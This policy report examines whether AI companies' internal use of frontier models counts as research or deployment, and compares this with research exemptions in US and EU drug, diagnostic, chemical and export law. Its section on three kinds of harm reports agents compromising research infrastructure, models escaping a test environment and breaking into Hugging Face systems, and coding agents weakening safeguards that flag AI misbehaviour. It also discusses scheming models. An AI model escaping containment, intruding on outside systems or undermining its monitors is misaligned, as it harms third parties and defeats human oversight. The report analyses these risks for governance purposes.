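# Where research ends and deployment begins for models used inside AI companies

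## What AI companies do with their models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models and sell access to them through apps or an API, an interface that other software can call. External release is when a company makes a model available to customers, partners or the public. Before then, the company's own staff use the model to write software, run experiments and help build the next model.

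Internal use is any use of a model by the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), like much of the literature, calls this "internal deployment" and defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Calling it deployment prejudges whether it legally counts as deployment or research, because many laws attach duties to deployment or sale and treat research more lightly. Internal use has features of both, since no customer has used the model, but it writes real code that may go into the next model.

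### From training to release

Training starts with a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software feeds the network text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In later rounds of reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the software adjusts the weights to favour whatever succeeded. The company periodically saves the weights as a checkpoint, which can run just as a finished model can. However, a checkpoint may lack some of the training that makes a released model behave as its makers intend. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, warns that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

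Evaluation means running a checkpoint through tests. Some tests measure ordinary skill, and others look for dangerous abilities. When looking for dangerous abilities, testers may remove safeguards to see everything the model can do. Companies compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a company's own policy, or a law, requires added safeguards. For example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, before releasing Astra, that the model was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

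Staff may meanwhile use a checkpoint in their work, often as an agent, which is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with tools such as a code editor, a browser or a computing cluster. If the company releases the model externally, it does so last.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides this sequence into three stages with different safeguards. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After external deployment, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour at scale. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training in the research stage runs offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt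 a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

Training, testing and internal use overlap in practice. A checkpoint is a set of files, so a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. On a single day it can test one copy for dangerous abilities, continue training a second, and have a third fix bugs for an engineer, so the stage has to be identified for each copy separately.

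OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, describes how it restricted its Astra-class models that summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which training ran, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and the company confined it to higher-security research environments. Within a week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using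 roughly a quarter of the chips in that work, when OpenAI had not yet finished assessing how dangerous Astra was. The figures cover training and experiments on the model, not the work Astra did for staff in the same weeks.

### What staff use the models for

Writing code is the oldest large use of models inside AI companies and still a dominant one. To see what other work its researchers gave to coding agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. Monitoring suits an agent because a training run can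 last for weeks and go wrong at any hour. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Together, these uses constitute automated AI research, the use of models to design, train or improve other models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing the company's model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including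 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Much internal use has nothing to do with research. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company and found agents joining staff chats and scheduling meetings. As agents spread, Anthropic closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Agents now write so much that even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their own agents produce. A law that covered all internal use of a frontier model would therefore cover a lot of clerical work. If the law exempted research, it would have to specify whether work on a sales contract counts as research.

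### How the in-house copy differs

Two copies of a model with the same weights can pose quite different risks, depending on their safeguards and who uses them. Customers get a model that refuses some requests, and they use it through content filters and an interface that meters and logs each call. Kwon and Casper write that staff inside the company often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies accept the added risk because they control the environment and know who the users are, and because a model that never refuses is more useful for research.

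Permissions differ even more. A model's permissions are what it is technically able to do, whatever its training inclines it to do. Kwon and Casper list several that a company would never grant to a customer's copy: reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other internal AI systems. Employees may also be able to change the model's standing instructions, which would let them redirect it deliberately, or by accident with a badly written prompt.

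How far a particular company goes in this direction is mostly unknown. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used internal models with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but they found no public evidence either way. The in-house copy is sometimes the more restricted one. OpenAI's offline training and its August restrictions on Astra are tighter than any limits paying customers face. Internal use differs from customer use in that the company chooses the configuration for itself and can change it overnight.

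### How much of the work models do

Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves, and each company counts something different.

In its September report, OpenAI added up how long agents ran for its research organisation and converted the total into eight-hour workdays. Before June, the agents' total was still below the human total. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent can do a great deal of work in an hour or almost none, so the ratio is better evidence of growth in agent use than of output.

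A second measure is the dollar value of the AI that researchers use. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and by October the figure was $2,400. For researchers at the 90th percentile it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. The median doubled about twice in about two months, which agrees with the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, based on growth curves that allow the rate to change partway. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, though, and it cautioned that the rise partly reflects moves to more expensive models and changes in how the agents operate. It also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers.

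Success rates say more about whether the agents are any use. They come from a follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Tasks that researchers gave to agents | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |
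| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August 1 to October 18) | – |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% (August 1 to October 18) | – |

Both the length of a task and its success are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify work sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes; the November comparison uses an updated method. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they learned between March and October which tasks an agent can handle, the success rate would rise without any change in the models, as OpenAI acknowledged. Human help remains common on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

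Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, which is the company's nearest equivalent to the 3.1 workdays. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That percentage depends heavily on what counts as leading. The figure that Stix and colleagues cite for Google, that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, dates from 2024 and is too old to compare with the others.

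METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

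The estimate of speed rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers cannot settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Even so, the speed-up is hard to explain without a large contribution from models used inside the company. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not account for it.

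### Three kinds of harm

The debate over internal use concerns three harms. A model may act against outsiders, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It may also damage its developer's research or later models. Stix and colleagues are most concerned here about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend and could go undetected while doing research on their successors. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported a smaller incident of this kind in October, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Finally, a company might gather power out of public view. Stix and colleagues argue that if AI research sped itself up enough, one company could build an economic and political advantage that democratic institutions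 would notice too late. This third harm remains hypothetical, and unlike the others, it could occur even if every model involved worked exactly as its makers wished.

### Why the law goes easier on research

A research exemption frees research from duties that apply to products, usually if certain conditions are met. A duty's trigger is the event or threshold at which it starts. For products, the trigger is usually supply to someone else.

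There are sound reasons for the arrangement. An experiment normally exposes few people, most of them trained staff, whereas a product reaches strangers who have to take its safety on trust. Research also changes from week to week, while a sale is easy to see and date. A regulator who had to approve each variation in the research would have nothing fixed to examine, and would delay much work that never leads to a product, along with some that makes products safer.

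Kwon and Casper find that the AI rules of 2025 inherited the same thinking from product regulation. The rules assume that development ends before deployment begins, that the risks come from use outside the company, and that duties should attach when a product enters the market. Not all older fields follow these assumptions so closely. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

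## How drug and chemical law separate research from products

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begins supervising a new medicine years before anyone can buy it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can regulate a new industrial chemical even if its maker never sells any. Both drug and chemical law regulate research less strictly, but neither treats the first sale as the end of research. In drug law, the distinction depends mainly on whether the drug has been given to a person. In chemical law, it depends mainly on what the maker is using the substance for and, in Europe, on the quantity.

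### From the laboratory bench to the first dose

A company with a compound that might lower blood pressure can test it on cells and then on rats without applying to the FDA. *Investigational New Drug Application* (Code of Federal Regulations, title 21, part 312) exempts a drug intended solely for laboratory tests or research animals, provided that anyone who ships it labels the package as not for use in humans, takes care that the recipient regularly does this kind of testing, and keeps a record of each shipment for two years. FDA officials may inspect and copy those records. The agency can also end the permission to ship if the research is unsafe or if someone is using the drug for anything other than genuine science.

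These conditions barely apply to work that stays in the company's building, because nothing is shipped. The company does not have to ask the FDA before it begins. Other laws still protect the staff and the animals, and animal safety studies that will support a later application must follow the FDA's standards for laboratory practice.

Before giving the compound to anyone, however, the company must submit an investigational new drug application, or IND. This requirement applies to any "clinical investigation", which means any experiment that involves giving a drug to one or more people or otherwise using it on them. An "experiment" is any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. These definitions don't exempt healthy volunteers or employees, so a company would need an IND even to dose one member of its own staff, in its own clinic and free of charge.

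An investigational new drug (IND) application sets out the general research plan, the protocol for each human study, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and how the company makes the drug. The FDA expects more information when a drug is novel or has known or suspected risks, and as the trials grow. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days of receiving the application, the application takes effect and dosing may start. The agency can also allow an earlier start. An ethics committee must review the study too, and subjects must ordinarily give informed consent.

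If the FDA objects, it imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay a study or suspend one already under way. For a first study in humans, the grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can give the order by telephone and then has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. During a hold on a running study, no new patients may start the drug, and patients already on it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

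A company can proceed without hearing from the FDA only if the agency has not yet objected to the study. Once the FDA has put a study on hold and the company has sent a complete response, the agency is supposed to answer within 30 days. Even if the answer is late, the study cannot resume without the agency's permission.

An investigational new drug application (IND) is legally a research exemption. A company normally needs approval before it can put a new drug into commerce, and an IND lifts that requirement so the company can ship the drug for trials. American drug law therefore has a loose exemption for work on cells and animals and a closely supervised one for work on people. A compound moves from the first to the second when the company first gives it to a person, whatever the company calls the project and however far off a sale may be.

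### Between the first dose and approval

Trials of a previously untested drug usually have three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people and is used to weigh benefits against risks and decide what information for doctors should go on the label. The phases can overlap with little effect on the legal scheme, because the duty to file begins with the first dose, regardless of when one phase ends and the next begins.

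In phase 1, the FDA concentrates on the safety of the subjects. In phases 2 and 3, it also examines whether the trials can produce good evidence, and it can put a study on hold if the design is clearly deficient. Throughout, the company must report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It also reports on all its studies once a year. The company does not have to make any of this public, and the FDA will not disclose even the existence of an IND unless someone has already made it public.

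Over the same years the company may not sell the drug commercially, test-market it, or promote it as safe or effective for the use under study. It can publish its findings and discuss them with other scientists. It can charge trial participants only with the FDA's written authorisation. To get this, it must show, among other things, that the drug is so expensive to supply that the trial could not go ahead without charging. Even then it may recover only the direct cost of supplying the drug, not the cost of research and development.

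To keep companies from staying in the research stage indefinitely, the Code of Federal Regulations forbids them to "unduly prolong" an investigation once the results appear strong enough to support an application for approval. The rule sets no deadline, so the FDA would have to argue over what counts as undue.

Doctors can sometimes use unapproved drugs outside research. Through a route called expanded access, a doctor can treat a seriously ill patient with an investigational drug when no comparable treatment exists. The purpose is to help that patient, and any data are a by-product. The FDA must still determine that the potential benefit justifies the risk and that the treatment will not interfere with trials that could lead to approval. In an emergency, an official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the paperwork is submitted afterwards. Drug law thus has a separate authorisation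 process for the practical use of an unreleased product, and a company cannot avoid oversight by showing that it was not experimenting.

After the trials, the company applies for approval with its results, and the FDA decides whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Ordinary sales can begin only after approval. The research rules can still apply to an approved drug. A new trial of a marketed drug needs its own IND if, for example, a different dose, route or group of patients would significantly raise the risk. A doctor doesn't need an IND to prescribe the same drug for an unapproved use in ordinary practice.

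### Tests that a laboratory makes and runs itself

A model that an AI company builds and uses itself is more like a diagnostic test than a drug, because a test can do its job without leaving its maker. A hospital laboratory might design a test for a rare mutation, prepare its own chemicals, and run the test on patients' samples. The laboratory sends the doctor only the result, but if that result is wrong, the patient may get the wrong treatment.

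Regulators call this a laboratory-developed test. The FDA maintained that the 1976 medical-device law covered such tests, but for decades it generally chose not to enforce that law against them. A separate federal programme, created by a 1988 statute, certifies the laboratories and checks the quality of their work but does not require FDA approval of each test. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos ranks the subject among the most contested in food and drug law.

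In May 2024 the FDA set out to end its leniency. Its rules already treated test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories as devices. The new rule added ten words to the definition to make clear that a test also counts as a device if a laboratory makes it. The agency planned to phase in the ordinary device requirements over four years, starting in May 2025.

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, sued. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule, a little over a month before the first requirements were due to start. He held that the FDA had exceeded its authority because the device law covers physical goods, whereas a laboratory that develops and performs a test provides a professional service, which Congress had dealt with in the 1988 statute. The FDA declined to appeal, according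 to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) by AABB, an association for blood and related therapies that had joined a coalition against the rule. On September 19, 2025, the FDA deleted the ten words.

The court ruled on legal authority, not on whether oversight would have been worth the cost. The FDA's estimates suggest that it would. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), which removed the rule, reverses the agency's calculation from when it adopted the rule, so that costs become savings and benefits become losses. Dropping the rule saves about $1.4 billion a year and gives up about $3.7 billion a year in benefits, in 2024 dollars over 20 years at a 7% discount rate. These estimates are highly uncertain, and their ranges overlap, with savings of $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion and lost benefits of $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion. The calculation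 also leaves out any effect on innovation, which was one of AABB's main objections.

The case is an awkward precedent for regulating internal use. Laboratories used the tests every day to guide patients' treatment, not as experiments. The tests escaped the device rules because the laboratory kept the product and supplied only the results. A law written around a product can fail to cover a consequential use if the maker and the user are the same organisation, even when nobody claims that the use is research.

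### The European conditions for in-house tests

The EU starts from the opposite default. Article 5(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), on in vitro diagnostic devices, treats a test that a health institution makes and uses itself as having been "put into service". In EU product law, a product is put into service when it is first used, and this triggers regulation separately from sale, so the regulation covers an in-house test from the start. Tests made for a performance study, which are closer to true research, follow other provisions.

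Article 5(5) then exempts the institution from most of the regulation if it meets certain conditions. The regulation's general safety and performance requirements still apply. The institution must have a quality management system for making and using the test, and its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189, a standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules where those apply. It must document why no equivalent test on the market would adequately meet its patients' needs. It must also review how the test performs in use and correct any problems. It may not transfer the test to another legal entity, and the exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale.

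Other conditions let outsiders find out what the institution is doing. It must publish a declaration identifying the test and its maker and stating that the test meets the safety requirements, or explaining which ones it does not fully meet and why. The institution must justify making, modifying and using the test if the national authority asks. For the highest-risk class, which includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV, its documents must be detailed enough for the authority to check the design, the manufacturing process and the performance data. Authorities may inspect the institution, and member states may restrict particular types of in-house test.

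Under Article 6 of the EU regulation, a test that is never put on the market must still comply if a business uses it to provide a diagnostic service, online or by other remote means, to someone in the EU. This applies even if the service is free. A company therefore cannot avoid the regulation by keeping a test in-house and selling only the results, as American laboratories can.

These conditions take work to meet and have been introduced slowly. According to the European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page, a 2022 amendment deferred the conditions for in-house tests. Most now apply, but a 2024 amendment postponed until the end of 2030 the duty to explain why no equivalent test on the market would do. The *EFLM position statement on the proposed 2025/0404(COD) IVDR Amendment of Article 5.5*, from the European federation for laboratory medicine, argues that the restrictions have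 especially harmed tests for rare diseases and precision cancer medicine. It says that thousands of tests were lost in the move to the new regulation. That total covers the whole regulation, so it doesn't show how many tests were lost because of the in-house conditions. The federation also represents the people who have to comply with those conditions.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules as part of a broader bill to simplify device regulation, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, reproduces the proposed wording, which would let one health institution transfer an in-house test to another in some circumstances, including a public health emergency, as long as both keep the test traceable. The exemption would also extend to laboratories that make tests exclusively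 for clinical trials.

### American chemical law: notice before manufacture

Stix and colleagues count new chemicals among the products most like advanced AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. Chemical law also has more developed rules than drug law for companies that make a substance purely for their own use, a situation that seldom arises with drugs.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical, meaning one that is not on the EPA's inventory of existing chemicals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for these rules, the 90 days begin when the EPA receives a complete notice, and the law allows the agency to extend them. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the company must also wait for the EPA to reach a finding on the chemical's risks, even if the 90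 days have passed. A drug trial, by contrast, can begin after 30 days if the FDA has not responded.

The notice is due before manufacture, even if the company never plans to sell the chemical. The duty applies to manufacture "for commercial purposes", which means making any amount of a chemical to obtain "an immediate or eventual commercial advantage for the manufacturer". A company that invents a solvent to clean its own machines gains such an advantage, so it has to notify the EPA unless an exemption applies, even though the solvent will stay on its premises.

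Many industrial processes create a substance in one step and consume it in the next. A company is exempt from giving notice of this intermediate if nobody intentionally removes it from the equipment. The exemption covers the reaction vessel and the pipes of a continuous process, but not a tank in which the company stores the substance after making it. Because this boundary is physical, an inspector could find it by walking through the plant.

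### The American research exemption

The notice rules do not cover research by universities and other non-profits unless it has an eventual commercial purpose. Company research almost always has one, so companies rely on the separate exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for research and development* (2024).

The company may make the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development. "Small" means no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, so the company may make a barrel of the chemical if an experiment needs that much. Having no fixed figure avoids an arbitrary cut-off but makes the limit hard to check from outside, because an inspector would first need to understand the experiment.

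The exemption requires a "technically qualified individual" to use the chemical or directly supervise its use. This person must be able to understand the health and environmental risks, and must be responsible for enforcing safe methods and for safety clearances covering purchase, storage, use and disposal. The exemption therefore depends on someone who has authority over the work as well as scientific training.

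The company must also review what it knows about the chemical's health effects and tell everyone working with it about any risk, including staff at other organisations to which it supplies the chemical directly. It can do this through labels, posted notices or letters. The company can skip the review if the work takes place solely in a contained laboratory that already follows prudent practices for chemicals of unknown toxicity. The rule protects employees, so the duty can apply even if the chemical never leaves the building. Export law goes further in one respect, because it can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

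A company does not have to apply for the research exemption from the EPA's review of new chemicals. The EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* explains that the company decides for itself whether it qualifies and must prove that it does if the agency asks. The EPA says legitimate research generally includes specific, monitored tests within a planned programme. Letting companies decide avoids delaying ordinary laboratory work, but it also means that the EPA may not hear of the work while a company relies on the exemption, and would probably discover a false claim only through an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

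The company loses the exemption if it uses any amount of the chemical for a commercial purpose other than research, apart from traces that remain as an impurity or as part of a manufactured article. Suppose a research team develops a new lubricant and tests it on a motor in the laboratory. The exemption covers that test, but the company loses it if the maintenance crew uses some of the same batch to keep the factory running, even though the lubricant has not changed and the company has sold none of it. The EPA allows a company to sell research chemicals to another company's laboratory for its own research, but forbids supplying them to consumers.

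The lubricant example shows that the exemption depends on how a substance is used and has little to do with whether it is sold. A paid transfer can still count as research, and a company can lose the exemption by using the substance internally without payment. The rule continues to apply when the substance moves from one department to another. It is less clear whether an AI company could separate a model's research uses from its other uses in the same way.

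The rule is less strict about leftovers. After the research ends, the company may burn the remaining chemical as fuel or react it to make other chemicals for sale.

Between research and full production, a company can apply to the EPA for permission to test-market a new chemical. If it shows that this poses no unreasonable risk, it can supply a predetermined amount to a defined number of potential customers for a set period. Drug law forbids test marketing, presumably because customers would be taking the drug.

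### Europe's limits of quantity and time

The EU's main chemicals law, the 2006 REACH regulation (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), relies more on numerical thresholds. A company must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency once it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. It must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market", but it forbids unregistered manufacture as well as sale. As in the United States, a company has duties even if it makes a substance only for its own use.

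REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Since registration also starts at one tonne, this definition seldom decides whether a company has to register. It matters mainly for the most dangerous substances, some of which need authorisation for each use, while others are restricted or banned. Scientific research is exempt from both sets of rules, so a laboratory can continue to study a substance that a factory may not use.

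The one-tonne limit is easy to state and, with production records, easy to check. But it is a crude measure of danger, because a kilogram of one substance can do more harm than a tonne of another. This is one reason REACH also requires controlled conditions below the limit.

A company turning an invention into a product may need far more than a tonne. A trial run in a pilot plant, a small version of a factory, can use several tonnes before anyone knows whether the process works. REACH has another exemption for this stage, called product and process orientated research and development. It frees the company from registration for five years and has no tonnage ceiling, but the quantity must not exceed what the research requires.

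A company that wants this exemption has to notify the regulator, unlike American companies claiming the TSCA exemption. It must give the agency the substance's identity, hazard classification, and estimated quantity, along with a list of participating customers. Work can begin two weeks later unless the agency says otherwise. The agency may set requirements to ensure that only staff of the company and the listed customers handle the substance, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that it never reaches the general public. It can also require the company to collect whatever is left at the end for disposal.

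The five years can be extended, usually by up to another five, if the company shows that its research programme justifies more time. The maximum extension is ten years for substances used exclusively to develop medicines and for substances that the company does not place on the market. Unlike the American exemption, this one has a final time limit. A company still running "trials" after 15 years would have to register like any other manufacturer, and the regulator would not have to prove that the trials were a pretence.

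REACH also has rules for intermediates that a company makes and consumes on one site. If the company never intentionally removes an intermediate from the equipment, except for sampling, REACH does not apply to it. If the company removes and stores the intermediate before using it in the next step, it must register the substance once the amount reaches one tonne a year. It can file a much shorter registration if it confirms that it rigorously contains the substance by technical means throughout the substance's life. The shorter registration requires only the hazard information the company already has and a description of its safety measures, with no new tests. Without that containment, the company must register in full.

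The duties on the intermediate are lighter because it is contained and has little chance of reaching anyone. Elsewhere, lighter duties depend on a research purpose, but the company doesn't need one here. The intermediate is part of ordinary commercial production, possibly thousands of tonnes a year. The full duties return if the company cannot show that it keeps the substance sealed in.

### What each exemption depends on

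The table omits American laboratory-developed tests because, since the 2025 ruling, they have been outside the FDA's device rules without having to meet any conditions.

| Exemption | Purpose | Quantity | Supervision | Exposure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs: laboratory and animal tests | Genuine scientific testing | No set limit | Shipper checks the recipient and keeps records | No human use | No limit |
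| US drugs: trials in people under an IND | Research; treatment has a separate route | Subjects and doses follow the protocol | FDA, ethics committee and qualified investigators | Subjects who ordinarily give informed consent | Starts after 30 days unless the FDA objects; no undue prolonging |
| EU diagnostics: in-house tests | Patient needs that tests on the market do not meet (from the end of 2030) | Below industrial scale | Quality system and compliant laboratory | Patients receive results; the test stays in one legal entity | No limit |
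| US chemicals: research and development | Research only | No more than reasonably necessary | Technically qualified individual | Warnings for those at risk; no consumers | No limit |
| EU chemicals: scientific research | Scientific research | Under one tonne a year | No named supervisor | Controlled conditions | No limit |
| EU chemicals: product and process research | Developing a product or process | Limited to what the research needs | Notice to the agency, which may set conditions | Agency can limit handling to staff of the company and listed customers | Five years, with possible extension |
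| EU chemicals: shorter registration for on-site intermediates | Making another substance on the same site | Registration starts at one tonne a year | Company confirms strict controls | Rigorous containment | No limit |

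## How export law treats research inside a company

US export law restricts who may receive sensitive goods, software and knowledge. Like US chemical law, it can impose duties on a company that has sold nothing. Those duties can start as soon as a particular person gets access to any of these, even an employee in the company's own laboratory.

### What counts as an export

The main American export rules for civilian items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover goods, software and "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department page, reproduces the legal definition of technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can take the form of a blueprint, a formula or a conversation.

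BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, starts by including nearly everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American items. Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS lists the more sensitive items on its Commerce Control List, and much of what is not on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

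Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export, and this includes transmitting a file. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

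Suppose a company in California makes a thermal camera, and sending the design drawings to India would require a licence. The company hires an Indian engineer on a US work visa. She counts as a foreign person because she is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with protected status, such as a refugee.

She can use the camera in the laboratory without a licence. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* explains that operating controlled equipment inside the United States does not require one, but access to the technology behind it may. If a colleague opens the drawings on a screen for her, or explains them at a whiteboard, the company has released technology to her. The law treats this as an export to India, even though the drawings never left the room, so the company needed a licence beforehand. The company also needs a licence to give her the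 password to the folder if it knows she will use it to open the drawings.

The relevant country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If she had since become a Canadian citizen, the company would need to check the rules for Canada. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer be a foreign person and the company could show her the drawings freely. Her reason for needing the drawings, whether for an experiment or to repair a customer's camera, does not affect whether an export has taken place.

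### Research that the company means to publish

The EAR do not apply to technology or software that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Without this exclusion, universities would have to consider a licence for every seminar with foreign students. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, work intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

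Company scientists can use this exclusion too, provided they are free to publish. They can still use it if they delay a paper briefly to protect a patent, or if a sponsor checks that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's secrets. The exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company lends controlled drawings to a research team, the drawings remain controlled even when the team's results are not.

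The exclusion can also end even if the work hasn't changed. Once a researcher or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the EAR. For example, a team could discuss a new alloy with a foreign colleague on Monday, but if managers decided that night to keep the recipe secret, the team would have to check on Tuesday whether further discussion needed a licence. If the company later lifted every restriction on publication, the results would qualify for the exclusion again.

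The exclusion therefore doesn't cover research that a company keeps secret, however basic the science. Export law is least strict about results that a company makes available to everyone. Almost the reverse is true in chemical law, where a company can have lighter duties if it keeps a substance contained.

An AI company that keeps a frontier model in-house does not intend to publish its weights, so the exclusion does not cover them. If the company published a paper on how it trained the model, the paper would be free of controls but the weights would not. The company could still need a licence to show the unpublished weights to a foreign colleague. If it posted the weights online for anyone to download and share without restriction, they would normally count as published and fall outside the EAR.

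The EU's exemption depends on the aim of the research. Its 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, does not control the transfer of technology for basic scientific research. It defines this as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not directed primarily towards a specific practical aim. A company could keep such work secret and still qualify. But training a model in order to sell it, or to speed up the company's own engineering, has a practical aim, so most in-house work on frontier models would fail the European test as well as the American one. However, the EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so showing controlled drawings to a foreign colleague in Munich is not ordinarily an export.

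### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS first tried to control model weights themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips, added an entry for weights to the control list. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the entry covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, counting both initial training and later rounds. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for a favoured group of countries and denial for the rest.

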